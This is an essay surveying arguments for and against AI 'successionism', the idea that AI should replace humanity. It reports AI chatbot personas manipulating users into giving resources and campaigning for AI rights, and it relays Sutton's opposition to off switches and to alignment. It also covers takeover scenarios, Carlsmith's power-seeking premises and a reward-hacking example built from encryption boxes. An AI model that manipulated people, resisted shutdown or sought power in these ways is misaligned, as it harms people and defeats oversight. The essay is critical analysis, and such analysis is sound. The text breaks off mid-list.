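Anyone who hopes that AI successors will be valuable relies on substrate independence, the idea that minds matter whatever they are made of. This idea combines a moral claim with a factual one. The moral claim, which few philosophers deny, is that if a silicon robot felt the pain a burned child feels, its pain would be just as bad. The factual claim is that silicon can support pain or any other experience, and philosophers disagree sharply about whether it can.

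In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), the philosopher Derek Shiller argues that artificial neurons in the right arrangement should produce a creature that acts as we do, because neurons seem to control everything we do and engineers already copy their main functions with growing success. Shiller admits that the creature might still feel nothing. But he thinks we would be under considerable pressure to believe that it felt something, because we already credit animals with experiences when similar processes in their heads make them behave like us.

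This argument is strongest for machines that closely imitate a brain. It gives much less support to a chatbot's claim to be in pain, because the chatbot learned to talk about pain from human writing and would probably talk the same way even if it felt nothing.

### Shiller's argument for replacement

Shiller takes substrate independence for granted in the rest of his article and argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction. His argument has four premises:

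1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they wish, including the capacity for happiness, love and creativity.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, irrational desires and bodies that decay.
3. If we can make future generations much better off without giving up much ourselves, we should do so, even if this changes who those generations are.
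4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and would support better lives if they went to artificial creatures instead of humans.

He argues that if all this is true, we should stop producing new humans once artificial lives use resources more efficiently than human lives and are significantly better.

Shiller's third premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, needs the most explanation. Suppose a government burns coal freely, leaving its country hot and poor 200 years later. The policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so in time everyone alive will owe their existence to it. If their lives are worth living, the policy has not made any of them worse off, because under a cleaner policy they would never have been born. Most people still think the policy is wrong. It seems to follow that we should care how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be.

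Most people accept this as a reason not to make the future worse, and Shiller thinks it is equally a reason to make the future better. When our choice determines who will exist, we are choosing between populations with different levels of well-being, not raising or lowering the well-being of a fixed group of people. He adds that most large policies do some good and some harm in the distant future, so we could hardly justify any of them if only the harm counted.

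Shiller applies the principle to artificial people as well as humans, because an artificial person who will live in 2200 is as much a future person as a human born that year. He doesn't want to force replacement on people who object or stop anyone from having children. He imagines each human generation being smaller than the last, with the final one enjoying the company of its artificial descendants. He leaves open whether this is a duty, but says it would be the "good and decent thing" for the species to do.

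Some people think that struggle and failure give life its depth. Shiller replies that designers could give artificial creatures exactly as much difficulty as is good for them, whereas evolution is very unlikely to have given us the ideal amount of hardships such as cancer. Others would rather improve humans, but he argues that our bodies are hard to repair and would still need a lot of food and space. If humans add to the diversity of the world, he thinks a token number in small communities would be enough to preserve it.

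The fourth premise is weaker than it looks, because Shiller considers only the resources of one planet, where a field that feeds humans cannot also hold a solar farm. Successors that could use the rest of the solar system would lose very little by leaving Earth to humans, who need less than a billionth of the Sun's light. His argument would still have some force, since that light might support a great many artificial lives. But there would be room for both a human world and a utopia, so it would not be necessary to choose between them.

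Shiller accepts that some readers will take his argument as a reason to reject one of his assumptions. He suggests they could deny that artificial minds are possible or that we could recognise one, insist that something about humans is irreplaceable, or hold that we owe future generations little. He does not mention the second premise, which AI safety researchers would probably attack first. Shiller assumes that a builder can reliably make a mind "deeply caring" and "wise", which would mean the builder had solved the alignment problem. He argues for how to use that ability but does not address whether anyone will have it before superintelligence arrives.

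Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, questions a related argument. He writes that the only morally compelling reason to become posthuman is that posthumans would be better off than we are, which is hard for us to judge. If posthumans are much like us, we can understand their happiness but have less reason to expect a vast improvement. If they are very different, we may have no good way to tell whether they are flourishing.

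### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who organised the New York symposium, defines a worthy successor to humanity as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. The definition is useful because it excludes an AI that is merely powerful enough to take over.

Faggella's two main criteria for a worthy successor are that it is conscious and that it keeps expanding what it can do and become. He calls the second autopoiesis, a term from biology for the way a living thing builds and maintains itself. He borrows the word "potentia" from the philosopher Spinoza for the whole range of powers that life can develop. Vox reports that at the symposium he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further and have experiences we cannot imagine,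 he asked, shouldn't we let it?

The image does not quite support replacement, because one torch can light another without going out. It also leaves open what a successor's experiences would be like. A conscious successor could be miserable, and a galaxy full of miserable minds would be worse than an empty one. In the interview *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, Faggella instead imagines a trillion years of simulated "post-human bliss". His examples include falling in love, eating ice cream and Shakespeare writing his best sonnet. These are human pleasures, and it is hard to see why a mind with no human ancestors or training would care for any of them.

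The astrophysicist Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, told Faggella that if the machines are conscious, humans should step aside. According to The Trajectory's *Martin Rees*, he thinks the real tragedy would be missing the chance to seed a far more diverse future, rather than losing our species. Like Faggella's criteria, his condition describes which successors would be good but does not make them likely.

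The philosopher John Danaher focuses more on what successors could do for us than on what they would gain. He argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that making them could give our own lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would continue after we died. People seem to need this kind of continuation. A scientist working on a disease that nobody will cure for a century might well give up if she learned that the world would end in fifty years. But Danaher's reason depends on the successors being somewhat like us, because the scientist would find little consolation in knowing that a self-repairing mining machine would outlive humanity.

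### Can survivors decide what is good?

Schmidhuber is dismissive of attempts to choose the successors' values in advance. In a written 2011 interview, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he said he expected users to give AIs many different goals, and physics and the supply of resources to determine which goals help an AI multiply. When he asked himself which values are good, he answered, "The survivors will define this in hindsight".

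This could be a prediction about opinion. Only beings that survive get to teach their values, so the views people or machines hold in the year 3000 will almost certainly be the survivors' views. That does not show that the survivors will be right. Slavery would have been just as bad if the slave states had won the American Civil War, even though more schoolbooks would have defended it.

Schmidhuber could instead mean that "good" is only what the survivors approve of. In that case no outcome can be bad, provided the winners approve of themselves. If the winner were a program that felt nothing, turned every planet into copies of itself and rated copying above everything else, the result would be good by this definition. A peaceful civilisation of happy machines would also be good if it won, but no better, because the definition has no standard for comparing the two.

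A person who held this view could not welcome succession as an improvement either. If every possible winner is good by definition, calling a world run by AI good does not set it apart from a world run by anyone else. The definition also doesn't help us decide what to build now, because we do not know who will survive.

Real survivors also don't always approve of how they came to survive. Many descendants of the winners of brutal conquests condemn those conquests because of what happened to the victims.

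Schmidhuber's answer is more useful as a warning about Shiller's second premise. Shiller imagines careful designers who choose kindness and wisdom. Schmidhuber expects that no one will choose for the whole system, and that AIs will become common because they are good at gaining resources and copying themselves. Kindness would spread only if it helped them do that. While people still controlled the resources, they might reward AIs for being kind, but Schmidhuber expects the competition to continue long after people have lost control.

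### Why strange minds might produce nothing worthwhile

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two critics of succession, would accept some futures that aren't human. In his 2023 essay *Cosmopolitan Values Don't Come Free*, Soares wrote that he would count it as a win if strange artificial minds filled the future and had their own kinds of fun, even if he could barely understand them. He expects something much worse, because he thinks an AI whose makers failed to give it good values would probably not care about fun, friendship or experience, its own or anyone else's.

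The reason goes back to Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value Is Fragile*. He argued that what people care about has many parts, and that losing even one can ruin the rest. His best example is boredom. Imagine an AI that shares nearly all our values but has no objection to repetition. It works out which single experience is best and replays it until the stars burn out. The universe is wasted even though the AI got love, beauty and happiness right. Yudkowsky compared this to dialling a phone number with one wrong digit, which does not connect you to someone similar to the person you wanted.

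Soares argues that humans enjoy play and feel sympathy partly because we evolved as animals that needed friends and had to raise helpless children. An AI with a different history may solve the same practical problems in other ways. For example, it could learn to cooperate by calculating what each partner will do, without feeling any warmth towards them. So if we would welcome sharing the universe with strange, happy minds, somebody has to build an AI that will let them exist.

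It isn't clear how fragile human values are in practice. Not every missing part would be as serious as boredom, and a future without one particular kind of joke would be fine. The example also depends on one AI having the power to impose its favourite experience everywhere, whereas several AIs with different tastes might produce some variety. Today's language models are also trained on an enormous amount of human writing. They can produce a very good explanation of what is wrong with endlessly repeating a single perfect afternoon, which many people in 2009 would not have expected.

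This last point weakens Yudkowsky's argument less than one might think, because knowing what people value is different from pursuing it. A skilled fraudster, for example, understands exactly what his victims want. But the problem looks less hopeless than it did in 2009, because models understand human values so well that nobody has to write them out by hand. Builders still have to make an AI act on that understanding and ensure that it continues to do so when it becomes far more powerful than they are.

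### A machine that loves secrets

Schmidhuber's curious agent is an example of how a plausible account of value can go wrong. The agent earns a reward whenever it compresses its observations better, and Schmidhuber thinks the same drive explains much of human art, music and science. In a 2011 paper on complex value systems, Yudkowsky pointed out that an agent could earn this reward without making any of those things, by creating encrypted data and then revealing the key.

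Suppose the agent builds a box that secretly picks a key 256 bits long and uses it to encrypt a million zeros. The result looks like random noise, so the agent finds no pattern and needs all one million bits to record it. Then the box displays the key. The agent can now describe the data as "a million zeros, encrypted with this key", which takes perhaps 1,000 bits. Its reward is

1,000,000 − 1,000 = 999,000 bits

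An agent that discovers the daily routine of a village might save 400 bits. It saves about 2,500 times as much with the box, and it can run the box again with a new key. With enough material, it could cover a planet with such boxes. It would score very highly by its own measure, but it would have learned nothing except the keys.

A defender of Schmidhuber could reply that his formula tests the old and the improved compressor on the same record. Once the compressor has learned to try every key it sees, the old version could shrink the data too, so the agent would get no further reward from the trick. This reply works only for some compressor designs.

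The agent would then need boxes that use a new kind of trick each time. That is a little closer to mathematics, or at least to a long series of puzzles, so the theory does capture something people like about science. But it leaves out nearly everything else. The formula has no term for whether anyone enjoys the puzzles, or for what happens to the people whose land the boxes stand on.

Other single measures of value fail in the same way when someone tries to maximise them. People who value humans for their complexity might want the future to contain as much complexity as possible. The usual mathematical measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that can produce a given piece of data. A good compression program can shrink *Hamlet* to about a quarter of its normal file size, because English is full of patterns. A file of the same size that records coin tosses, one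 bit per toss, can hardly be shrunk at all, so by this measure it would be about four times as valuable as the play.

Maximising entropy, a measure of disorder, would be no better. It would favour a gas that has spread out evenly, while maximising order would favour a perfect crystal at absolute zero, where nothing happens. Intelligence seems more promising, but perhaps only because it has no agreed formula, so we can't calculate what the maximum would look like. Intelligence can also serve almost any purpose, including torture.

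However, supporters of succession do not have to maximise anything. Someone might spend years with an AI, find it kinder and wiser than any person she knows, and prefer to leave the world to beings like it. She would be using the same judgement people use to choose a guardian for their children. Faggella hopes for an ever-growing range of powers, which can also mean an open-ended process with room for many kinds of individual and no quantity to maximise.

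These are much better versions of the view, but they rely on human values to tell a good successor from a bad one. The woman who admires her AI admires its kindness and wisdom. An open-ended process could develop new forms of cruelty as easily as new forms of art, so someone has to judge that the art is better. People who defend succession in this way therefore agree with Yudkowsky about what a successor needs, but they are more confident that AI will have it, or that people will be able to tell whether it does.

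The Vox article objects that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to humans. The first claim is a good reply to anyone who thinks the universe itself would benefit from more complexity. It doesn't count against conscious successors, because they would be someone too, and their lives could be valuable to them.

### Whether anyone would be there

If the successors feel nothing, their happiness can't be a reason to welcome them. They could still prove theorems and build cities on Mars, but nobody would understand the theorems or enjoy the cities. The man at the New York symposium thought the human spirit would live on in machines trained on human text, but those machines may preserve the text with nobody there to understand it.

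The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks AI is unlikely to become conscious if it continues along its present path. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he challenges the assumption that performing the right computation is enough for consciousness, and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks artificial consciousness would become more plausible as AI became more like a brain or a living thing.

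People who doubt that AI can be conscious sometimes argue that consciousness requires autopoiesis, the ability of a system to maintain and construct itself. A living cell constantly rebuilds the parts that keep it alive, but a computer program does not normally repair its own chips. In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel replies that he does not see why consciousness should require autopoiesis. Even if it does, he thinks engineers could design fairly standard AI systems that have it, and he describes a minimal example.

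Schwitzgebel's reply weakens this particular argument against machine consciousness, but it doesn't show that any machine is conscious. It also matters for Faggella, who wants successors that are both conscious and autopoietic, meaning that they build and maintain themselves. If Seth is broadly right, autopoietic successors might be better candidates for consciousness than today's data centres. If he is wrong, fully autopoietic machines, such as self-repairing factories, could spread through the galaxy without feeling anything.

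Some people may reply that the possible gain is worth the risk. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a human future is worth 1, a future of happy conscious machines is worth 10, and one of unconscious machines is worth nothing. If the chance that the machines are conscious is 20 percent, and we assume that conscious ones would be happy, then replacing humanity now has an expected value of

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2

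This is twice the value of keeping humans, but the result depends almost entirely on the 10, which nobody knows how to measure. A more enthusiastic person could use 1,000 instead and justify replacement at a chance of one in 500.

But there is a third choice. Humanity could wait until it understands consciousness better, and then hand over only if the machines turn out to be conscious. With the original figures, waiting is worth

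0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8

minus whatever is lost during the delay. If the future could last for millions of years, a century's delay costs very little of it. Waiting helps only if people can eventually answer the question, and Shiller himself finds it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether we had created artificial minds. Even so, researchers have barely begun to study the question in machines, so it is too early to conclude that they never will answer it.

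### Would human descendants do any better?

The economist Robin Hanson argues that human values have changed greatly over history and will go on changing with or without AI, so they may not last even if people stay in charge. A medieval monk would find much of modern life wicked, and we might feel the same about life in the year 4000. Hanson regards AI systems as our descendants, and thinks that much of the fear of AI is a fear that the future will be different. He sees little reason to control their values if we don't try to control those of our distant human descendants.

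Hanson is right that a human future would not preserve everything we now value, so it would be a mistake to compare AI with a humanity that never changes. But human values have so far drifted within limits, because every generation is born with much the same capacity for pain, affection and boredom. A Stone Age baby would probably grow up quite normally today. An AI has no such inheritance unless its makers provide it, and values would also drift faster among machines that can redesign themselves in days. Hanson's comparison becomes stronger if humans start to redesign their own minds, because they could then lose the same inheritance.

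The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this challenge in his 2024 essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*. He points out that the fragility argument may prove more than its supporters want. If a powerful mind would cause disaster by pursuing slightly different values to the limit, then each of us has reason to fear other people's values as well as an AI's, since no two people have exactly the same values. Someone who took this seriously might try to take control of the future from everyone else.

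Carlsmith does not want anyone to do that. He answers that the main thing wrong with the AIs in the usual disaster stories is that they kill people and take their property, rather than that they are different. We would condemn humans who did those things. He also cares about how values change. We can welcome new values that people reach by thinking, arguing and learning from experience without accepting values that somebody imposes on them.

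This is a good answer to the charge of double standards, but it doesn't guarantee a good future, because people have reasoned their way into terrible beliefs. Still, when values change through open argument, people who see that something has gone wrong can persuade others to turn back. Slavery lost its defenders partly in this way. After a rapid AI takeover, nobody could make such a correction unless the AI itself cared about getting it right.

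*Why I am not a successionist* makes a related distinction with a thought experiment in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. Our own evolution from apes was different, because the apes' descendants became us instead of giving way to another species. The story shows that people care about descent as well as the quality of the result. Descent aside, the new world could well be worth having, since the llamas are good by assumption.

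Some people hope to avoid the choice by becoming the successors themselves. Torres (2026) argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that talk of AI replacing us hides how many people in Silicon Valley want posthumans to take over from our species, as long as they are transformed human beings. These people want an aligned superintelligence that would help them merge with machines or upload their minds. Torres opposes this plan as well as replacement by AI, and thinks it too points towards the end of our biological species. Uploaded people would at least begin with human values, unlike an AI that starts with none, but they might not keep those values. Moravec expected competition to make uploaded minds replace their human parts one by one, until nothing human remained.

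Faggella interviewed Carlsmith for his series on worthy successors. According to The Trajectory's *Joe Carlsmith*, Carlsmith thinks of the successor as a wiser civilisation rather than a single AI. In this civilisation, AI helps people think more clearly and find out what is actually good. Such a civilisation might eventually decide that Shiller was right and let the human population dwindle, but it would at least have had time to find out whether the machines could feel anything.

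## Can replacement be justified to the people replaced?

Even if AI successors would live better lives than ours, that would not by itself entitle anyone to get rid of the people already here. A government that knocks down a house to build a railway owes the owner a reason and the price of another house, however many passengers will benefit. People displaced by AI could lose much more than a house, and if they died, nobody could compensate them.

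Defenders of succession reply that preferring humans is a prejudice, that controlling capable AIs is slavery, that loving parents would not want an off switch for their children, and that most species die out anyway.

### The charge of speciesism

At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page predicted that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and that the best would win. Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist". The *New York Times* reported the exchange, and *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the report at length.

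Speciesism means giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species. According to *Science and Speciesism*, the philosopher Peter Singer took the word from Richard Ryder and used it in *Animal Liberation* (1975) to attack how humans treat other animals. Page used it to criticize people who don't want machines to replace them.

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded a company that aims to automate all work, has developed the charge more carefully. In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, he argues that future AIs will quite likely have interests that matter, and that it would be arbitrary to discount those interests because the AIs run on silicon or were produced by training instead of natural selection. *The standard case for delaying AI* applies this argument to effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. It accepts that they could consistently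 favour delay if they thought AIs would feel nothing or would cause great suffering, but claims that their usual argument relies on neither point and simply gives priority to the survival of the human species.

A thought experiment can test whether people object to replacement because they favor their own species. In it, a company could raise a new generation of humans, healthier, kinder and happier than anyone alive, but only by taking the food and homes of the eight billion people who exist now. Most of us would side with the existing people, because they have a claim to the lives they are already living. This can't be speciesist, since the newcomers would also be human. Conscious AIs would have the same claim once they existed, and an AI that wiped out humans to make room for itself would be disregarding ours.

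A strict utilitarian, who counts only total well-being, could accept the company's plan too. That is consistent, but it makes the dispute about whether anyone may sacrifice some people to produce a larger total, not about species. A person can reject such a sacrifice while caring a great deal about machines, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. If Anyone Builds It says that humanity should build superintelligence someday and should welcome minds very unlike our own, but that killing everyone who stands in the way of such a future is "supervillain behavior".

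The blogger Scott Alexander (2024), in *Should The Future Be Human?*, makes the point by imagining an alien fleet on its way to kill us and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious, with hopes of their own. Alexander bets that even Page would want humans to fight them off. He thinks it would be very strange to call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out Native Americans. The aliens would violate the basic rights to life, liberty and property. He adds that if they want to kill us, they are not as superior as they think. This is a serious difficulty for Page's picture of a contest that the best will win, because the stronger side can win a war without being the better one.

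### Loyalty to one's own kind

The English philosopher Bernard Williams, who died in 2003, went further in his lecture "The Human Prejudice", where he defended giving people special consideration simply because they are human. In his own summary, on the University of Oregon's page of the same title, he says that philosophers who liken this to racism are making "an attempt to project human attitudes onto the universe".

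Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, sets out Williams's argument. People once believed that humans had a special importance in the scheme of things, for instance because God had given it to them. Williams thought that there was no such cosmic scale of importance, so humans could not rank high or low on it. He relied instead on the more modest fact that human beings matter more to us. Critics want a better reason, and usually propose that some property matters, such as rationality or the ability to feel. Williams asked why those properties should matter. If critics answer that we care about them, the same is true of human beings. If they answer that it is "simply better" for the world to contain them, they are assuming the cosmic scale again.

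This objection applies more strongly to Sutton than to Singer. Sutton appealed to the "point of view of the universe", a phrase that goes back to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, and said he would accept human extinction if we were holding the universe back. But the universe has no goals, so we can't hold it back. If Sutton means only that he would prefer a universe with more intelligence, that is a human preference, and other people may prefer to go on living.

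Williams also imagined aliens, but his are wiser and better than we are and conclude that removing us would improve the world. This is almost exactly Sutton's condition. Williams suspected that people who had given up the human prejudice would end up as collaborators, because they could never be sure that their reluctance to die was not another self-serving bias. He thought the only question left would be "Which side are you on?" (quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth*, 2011). The same question is the subtitle of Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, which attacks Moravec's and Sutton's views.

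The obvious worry is that racists also appeal to loyalty to their own kind. A set of teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, asks which group loyalties are acceptable and why loyalty to humanity should need no justification when others do. The Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that a racist could treat "he's white" as a basic reason, just as Williams treats "it's a human being". He also denies that his side needs a cosmic scale, since people can value rationality and hate suffering from an ordinary human point of view. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes work. Racists have mostly felt obliged to invent facts about other races' intelligence, whereas nobody asks for a further reason to pull a human being out of a fire.

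Savulescu has the stronger argument in that exchange. Racism would be no more acceptable if racists stopped making excuses for it, so we cannot work out how we may treat outsiders from loyalty alone. Speaking of Research, a group that defends experiments on animals, quotes Williams with approval. But people need only a limited loyalty to refuse to be replaced. A mother may rescue her own child from a burning building before a stranger's, but she may not take the stranger's kidney to keep her child alive. Similarly, people may defend their lives and their world against a superior rival, but that does not entitle them to abuse the rival. Grau claims only that being human can count morally, and leaves open when and how much.

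### Slavery and the off switch

Sutton's strongest moral argument, which Rifat reports from Toronto, is that it would be wrong to enslave powerful AI systems. In a 2016 interview quoted in Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that unless humans and AI merge, "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us".

If an AI can suffer and has plans of its own, making it work forever without rights would be a grave wrong. But people who escaped slavery gained the protections that others already had, and nobody else had to die out for that to happen. AIs could likewise have rights against cruelty, deletion and forced labour without taking over the planet.

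Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, says he would bring even AIs with inhuman preferences into the legal system and give them "some control of the future", as he would with children. This would be difficult to put into practice because children take about eighteen years to reach voting age, while software can copy itself in minutes. A single AI that doubled its numbers every day would outnumber the world's 8.3 billion people after 33 days. With one vote each, the copies would win every election. Equal rights could therefore allow AIs to supersede humanity legally, unless the law restricted copying or gave the copies a shared vote.

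Barnett asks anyone who would treat AIs differently from a human child or adult to name a specific ethical reason. One reason is that AIs could multiply overnight, and it would apply equally to a human who could do so. Another is that nobody can yet check what a very capable AI would do with its freedom. Similarly, health officials may confine a traveller who carries a dangerous infection, although she has done nothing wrong and is fully a person. In return they owe her good care and must release her once the danger has passed.

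A defender of AI rights could reply that quarantine ends, whereas nobody has a test for when to release a superintelligence. This is a fair objection to confining such a mind, and also a strong reason not to create it yet. Altman's choice between enslaving and being enslaved leaves out the option of waiting, which would enslave no one.

Sutton's comparison of an AI's off switch with a button for turning off a child has a similar weakness. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes him as saying that we guide and teach our children, "but ultimately, they grow into their own beings". They do, but parents of a two-year-old lock up the bleach and hold her hand near traffic, and relax these controls as she shows better judgement. They can also expect her to develop roughly as other children have, while the builders of a new kind of mind have no earlier generations to go by.

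Turning off an AI may not even resemble killing a child. If, as Sutton himself says, a stopped AI resumes when the power returns, turning it off is more like putting someone under anaesthetic, provided that nobody deletes the program. An AI paused forever would still lose everything it might have done, so a decent society would need rules about when to turn an AI off and for how long.

Sutton's comparison with parents also implies a limit on how AIs may replace us, though he does not draw that conclusion. Children normally share the world with their parents for decades and take over as the parents retire or die, without driving them out. Many legal systems bar a murderer from inheriting the victim's property, even if the murderer is an only child and would manage the property better. If AIs are our heirs, they should not be allowed to inherit the world by killing us either.

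### Dying out by choice

In his 2015 talk, Sutton pointed out that most species go extinct and said it was "kind of arrogant" to think that our form should last forever. But few people who object to being replaced think that humans will last forever. A typical mammal species survives for about a million years, and ours is about 300,000 years old, so the record of other species gives us no reason to hurry our replacement.

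How a species ends matters much more than the fact that it ends. Émile Torres, a philosopher who calls views like Sutton's "pro-extinctionism", distinguishes in the book *Human Extinction* (2023) between going extinct and being extinct. Going extinct is a process that living people go through, and it can involve terror, pain and early death. Being extinct is the state afterwards, when no humans are left to mind it. Someone who sees nothing wrong with a world without humans may still think almost every way of getting there would be monstrous.

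There is at least one gentle way to replace humanity without killing anyone. If every couple had a single child, the population would halve with each generation. After ten generations, or about 300 years, roughly eight million people would remain, and the last person would die after about a thousand years. The final generations might have a hard time, but in principle capable machines could look after them.

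In practice, some people would want large families, and their descendants would make up a growing share of the population. Humanity would then stop shrinking unless somebody prevented those people from having children. That would make the extinction involuntary. So a process that respected everyone's choice would probably leave some humans alive indefinitely. Nearly every forecast of succession also allows decades for it rather than a thousand years.

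Consent also requires that people understand what they are agreeing to. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* points out that some personas of one version of ChatGPT have already persuaded users to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights. A superintelligence could presumably persuade far more people, and their agreement would be better evidence of its skill at persuasion than of what is in their interests.

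Some people may hope to keep up with AI by merging with it. In 2017, Truthdig reports, Altman wrote that humans could either "fade into an evolutionary tree branch" or work out how to merge with AI. Alexander doubts that merging would keep people competitive. He notes that for about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs alone, but now the human adds nothing. A person who accepts a brain implant because everyone else has been left behind has not freely chosen the situation that made her want it.

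*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* complains that nobody voted to build machines that can replace people, and argues that a democratic process would start by asking whether to build them at all. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI, and says that legitimate democratic processes must govern the technology. The complaint stands even if he is sincere, because companies are building the technology before any such process has decided whether they should. Even a vote would not settle everything, because a majority can agree to take risks on behalf of a country but can't give up the lives of people who voted against it.

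### Can Sutton have it both ways?

Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary, but he told Price that humanity's end could be "OK" if we were holding the universe back.

These statements are compatible if Sutton's answer to Price is only about the outcome and his remark to Patel is about how we get there. A person can think it would be fine for an old village to stand empty and still oppose evicting the villagers. On this reading, Sutton would accept a world without humans only if the last of them had given it up willingly. But in the exchange as Slashdot reproduces it, Price had asked about AIs that decided to wipe out humanity. Sutton may have answered a broader question than the one Price asked, though he had raised the violent case himself in his 2015 talk.

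Perhaps he thinks consent matters but a large enough gain could outweigh it. That would also remove the contradiction, but it would leave people without protection when they most needed it, with powerful AIs sure they could improve the universe and humans refusing to make way.

If consent is a real condition, as the more charitable reading holds, Sutton is committed to more than he has said. He must object to AIs that would kill people who refuse, and he should want some means of stopping them. Yet he opposes off switches, limits on computing power and attempts to align AI with human goals. He hopes that AIs brought up in a cooperative world will cooperate. They may, but a promise that change will be voluntary gives people little protection if it depends entirely on the good behaviour of AIs stronger than they are.

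### Why the idea appeals to people

Some critics focus more on why people believe this. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who works at Microsoft but does not speak for it, told Price about conversations he had heard at AI researchers' dinners and parties. Landymore quotes him describing a mood in which people who favour humans over AI are seen as "infested with a reprehensible mind virus". Lanier had also heard at conferences that having children makes people too committed to the human species, an idea he called "crazy". His account is useful because people say things at dinner that they would not publish, but it is only one man's impression.

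In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit tries to explain why the idea appeals to researchers. Many know the arguments that AI could be disastrous but are building it anyway, and they want to think of themselves as good people. They may also be sad about becoming obsolete, afraid of a catastrophe, anxious to be on the winning side of history, and used to thinking of technology as progress. The belief that AI is humanity's worthy child relieves all these tensions and casts the builder as a hero. Kulveit therefore expects such beliefs to spread whether or not they are true.

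In her May 2026 Vox essay on successionists, Sigal Samuel traces their vision to old religious ideas about salvation and transcendence. She wants a new humanism to oppose it. Her essay opens with Brad Carson, a former congressman, exclaiming that AI should be "a tool that allows human flourishing".

The successionists could be right even if all these explanations are correct. A doctor may warn patients about smoking because he enjoys feeling superior, but smoking still causes cancer. One commenter on Kulveit's essay objected that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering them, and that someone could write a very similar essay about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about the ideas of people who predict doom. Another commenter suggested that most successionists never feel the fear or sadness that their belief is supposed to relieve.

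In an appendix, Kulveit raises direct objections that need answers. He writes that most people want their children to inherit the future, and that the main ways to override that wish are force and trickery. He also accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, then acting as if they had shown that the likely kinds would be good.

The other side also offers an explanation in place of an argument when it talks of a mind virus. Parents probably are biased in favour of a world with their children in it, and that would matter if they were being asked to judge impartially between humans and AI. But they are among the people who would have to give up their world, and their attachment to their children is a large part of what they would lose.

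## What a probability of catastrophe means for someone who accepts succession

A p(doom) combines a prediction about what AI will do with a judgement about which outcomes are catastrophic, and people usually publish only the combined figure. Two people who agree completely about what will happen can therefore report very different probabilities of catastrophe if one wants to leave the world to her children and the other would gladly leave it to machines.

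### How the judgement enters the number

To calculate the figure, list the possible outcomes in such a way that exactly one of them will happen. Give each outcome a probability p and a verdict c, which is 1 if the outcome counts as a catastrophe and 0 if it does not. Then

probability of catastrophe = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

Better evidence about AI can change the p's. It can't settle the c's, which depend on what a person values.

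The following forecast is invented, but it covers most of the outcomes people have in mind when they talk about succession. The last four columns give the verdicts of four people who accept the forecast but define catastrophe differently: as any loss of human control, any human extinction, any killing of humanity, or only the loss of everything valuable.

| Outcome | Probability | Loss of control | Extinction | Killing | Loss of value |
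|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans stay in charge | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Humans live on without power | 30% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Humans die out by choice | 20% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Valuable successors kill everyone | 15% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Worthless successors kill everyone | 15% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Probability of catastrophe** | | **80%** | **50%** | **30%** | **15%** |

The four people agree on everything a forecaster could check, but the highest figure is more than five times the lowest. The last column assumes that humans who die out by choice leave valuable successors. If those successors were worthless too, the figure in that column would rise to 35 percent.

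Two people can also give the same figure but expect different futures. Someone who counts every loss of control as a catastrophe and thinks humans have an 85 percent chance of staying in charge also arrives at 15 percent. She expects the future to go on much as the past has, while the person in the last column expects humans to lose control and probably doesn't mind.

The verdicts can also fall between 0 and 1. Someone might consider life without power half as bad as being killed, and give it 0.5. If she gives both kinds of killing 1 and everything else 0, her total is 0.5 × 30 + 30 = 45 percent. This total is her expected loss as a share of the worst possible loss, and no longer the probability of any event. It may be more useful for deciding what to do, but it is even more personal.

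### Carlsmith's last premise

Most published estimates don't separate the prediction from the verdict. Joe Carlsmith did so in 2021, when he worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke one route to catastrophe into six premises, all about the period up to 2070, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

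1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what gaining power would involve (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage in total (65%).
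5. They permanently disempower roughly all of humanity (40%).
6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

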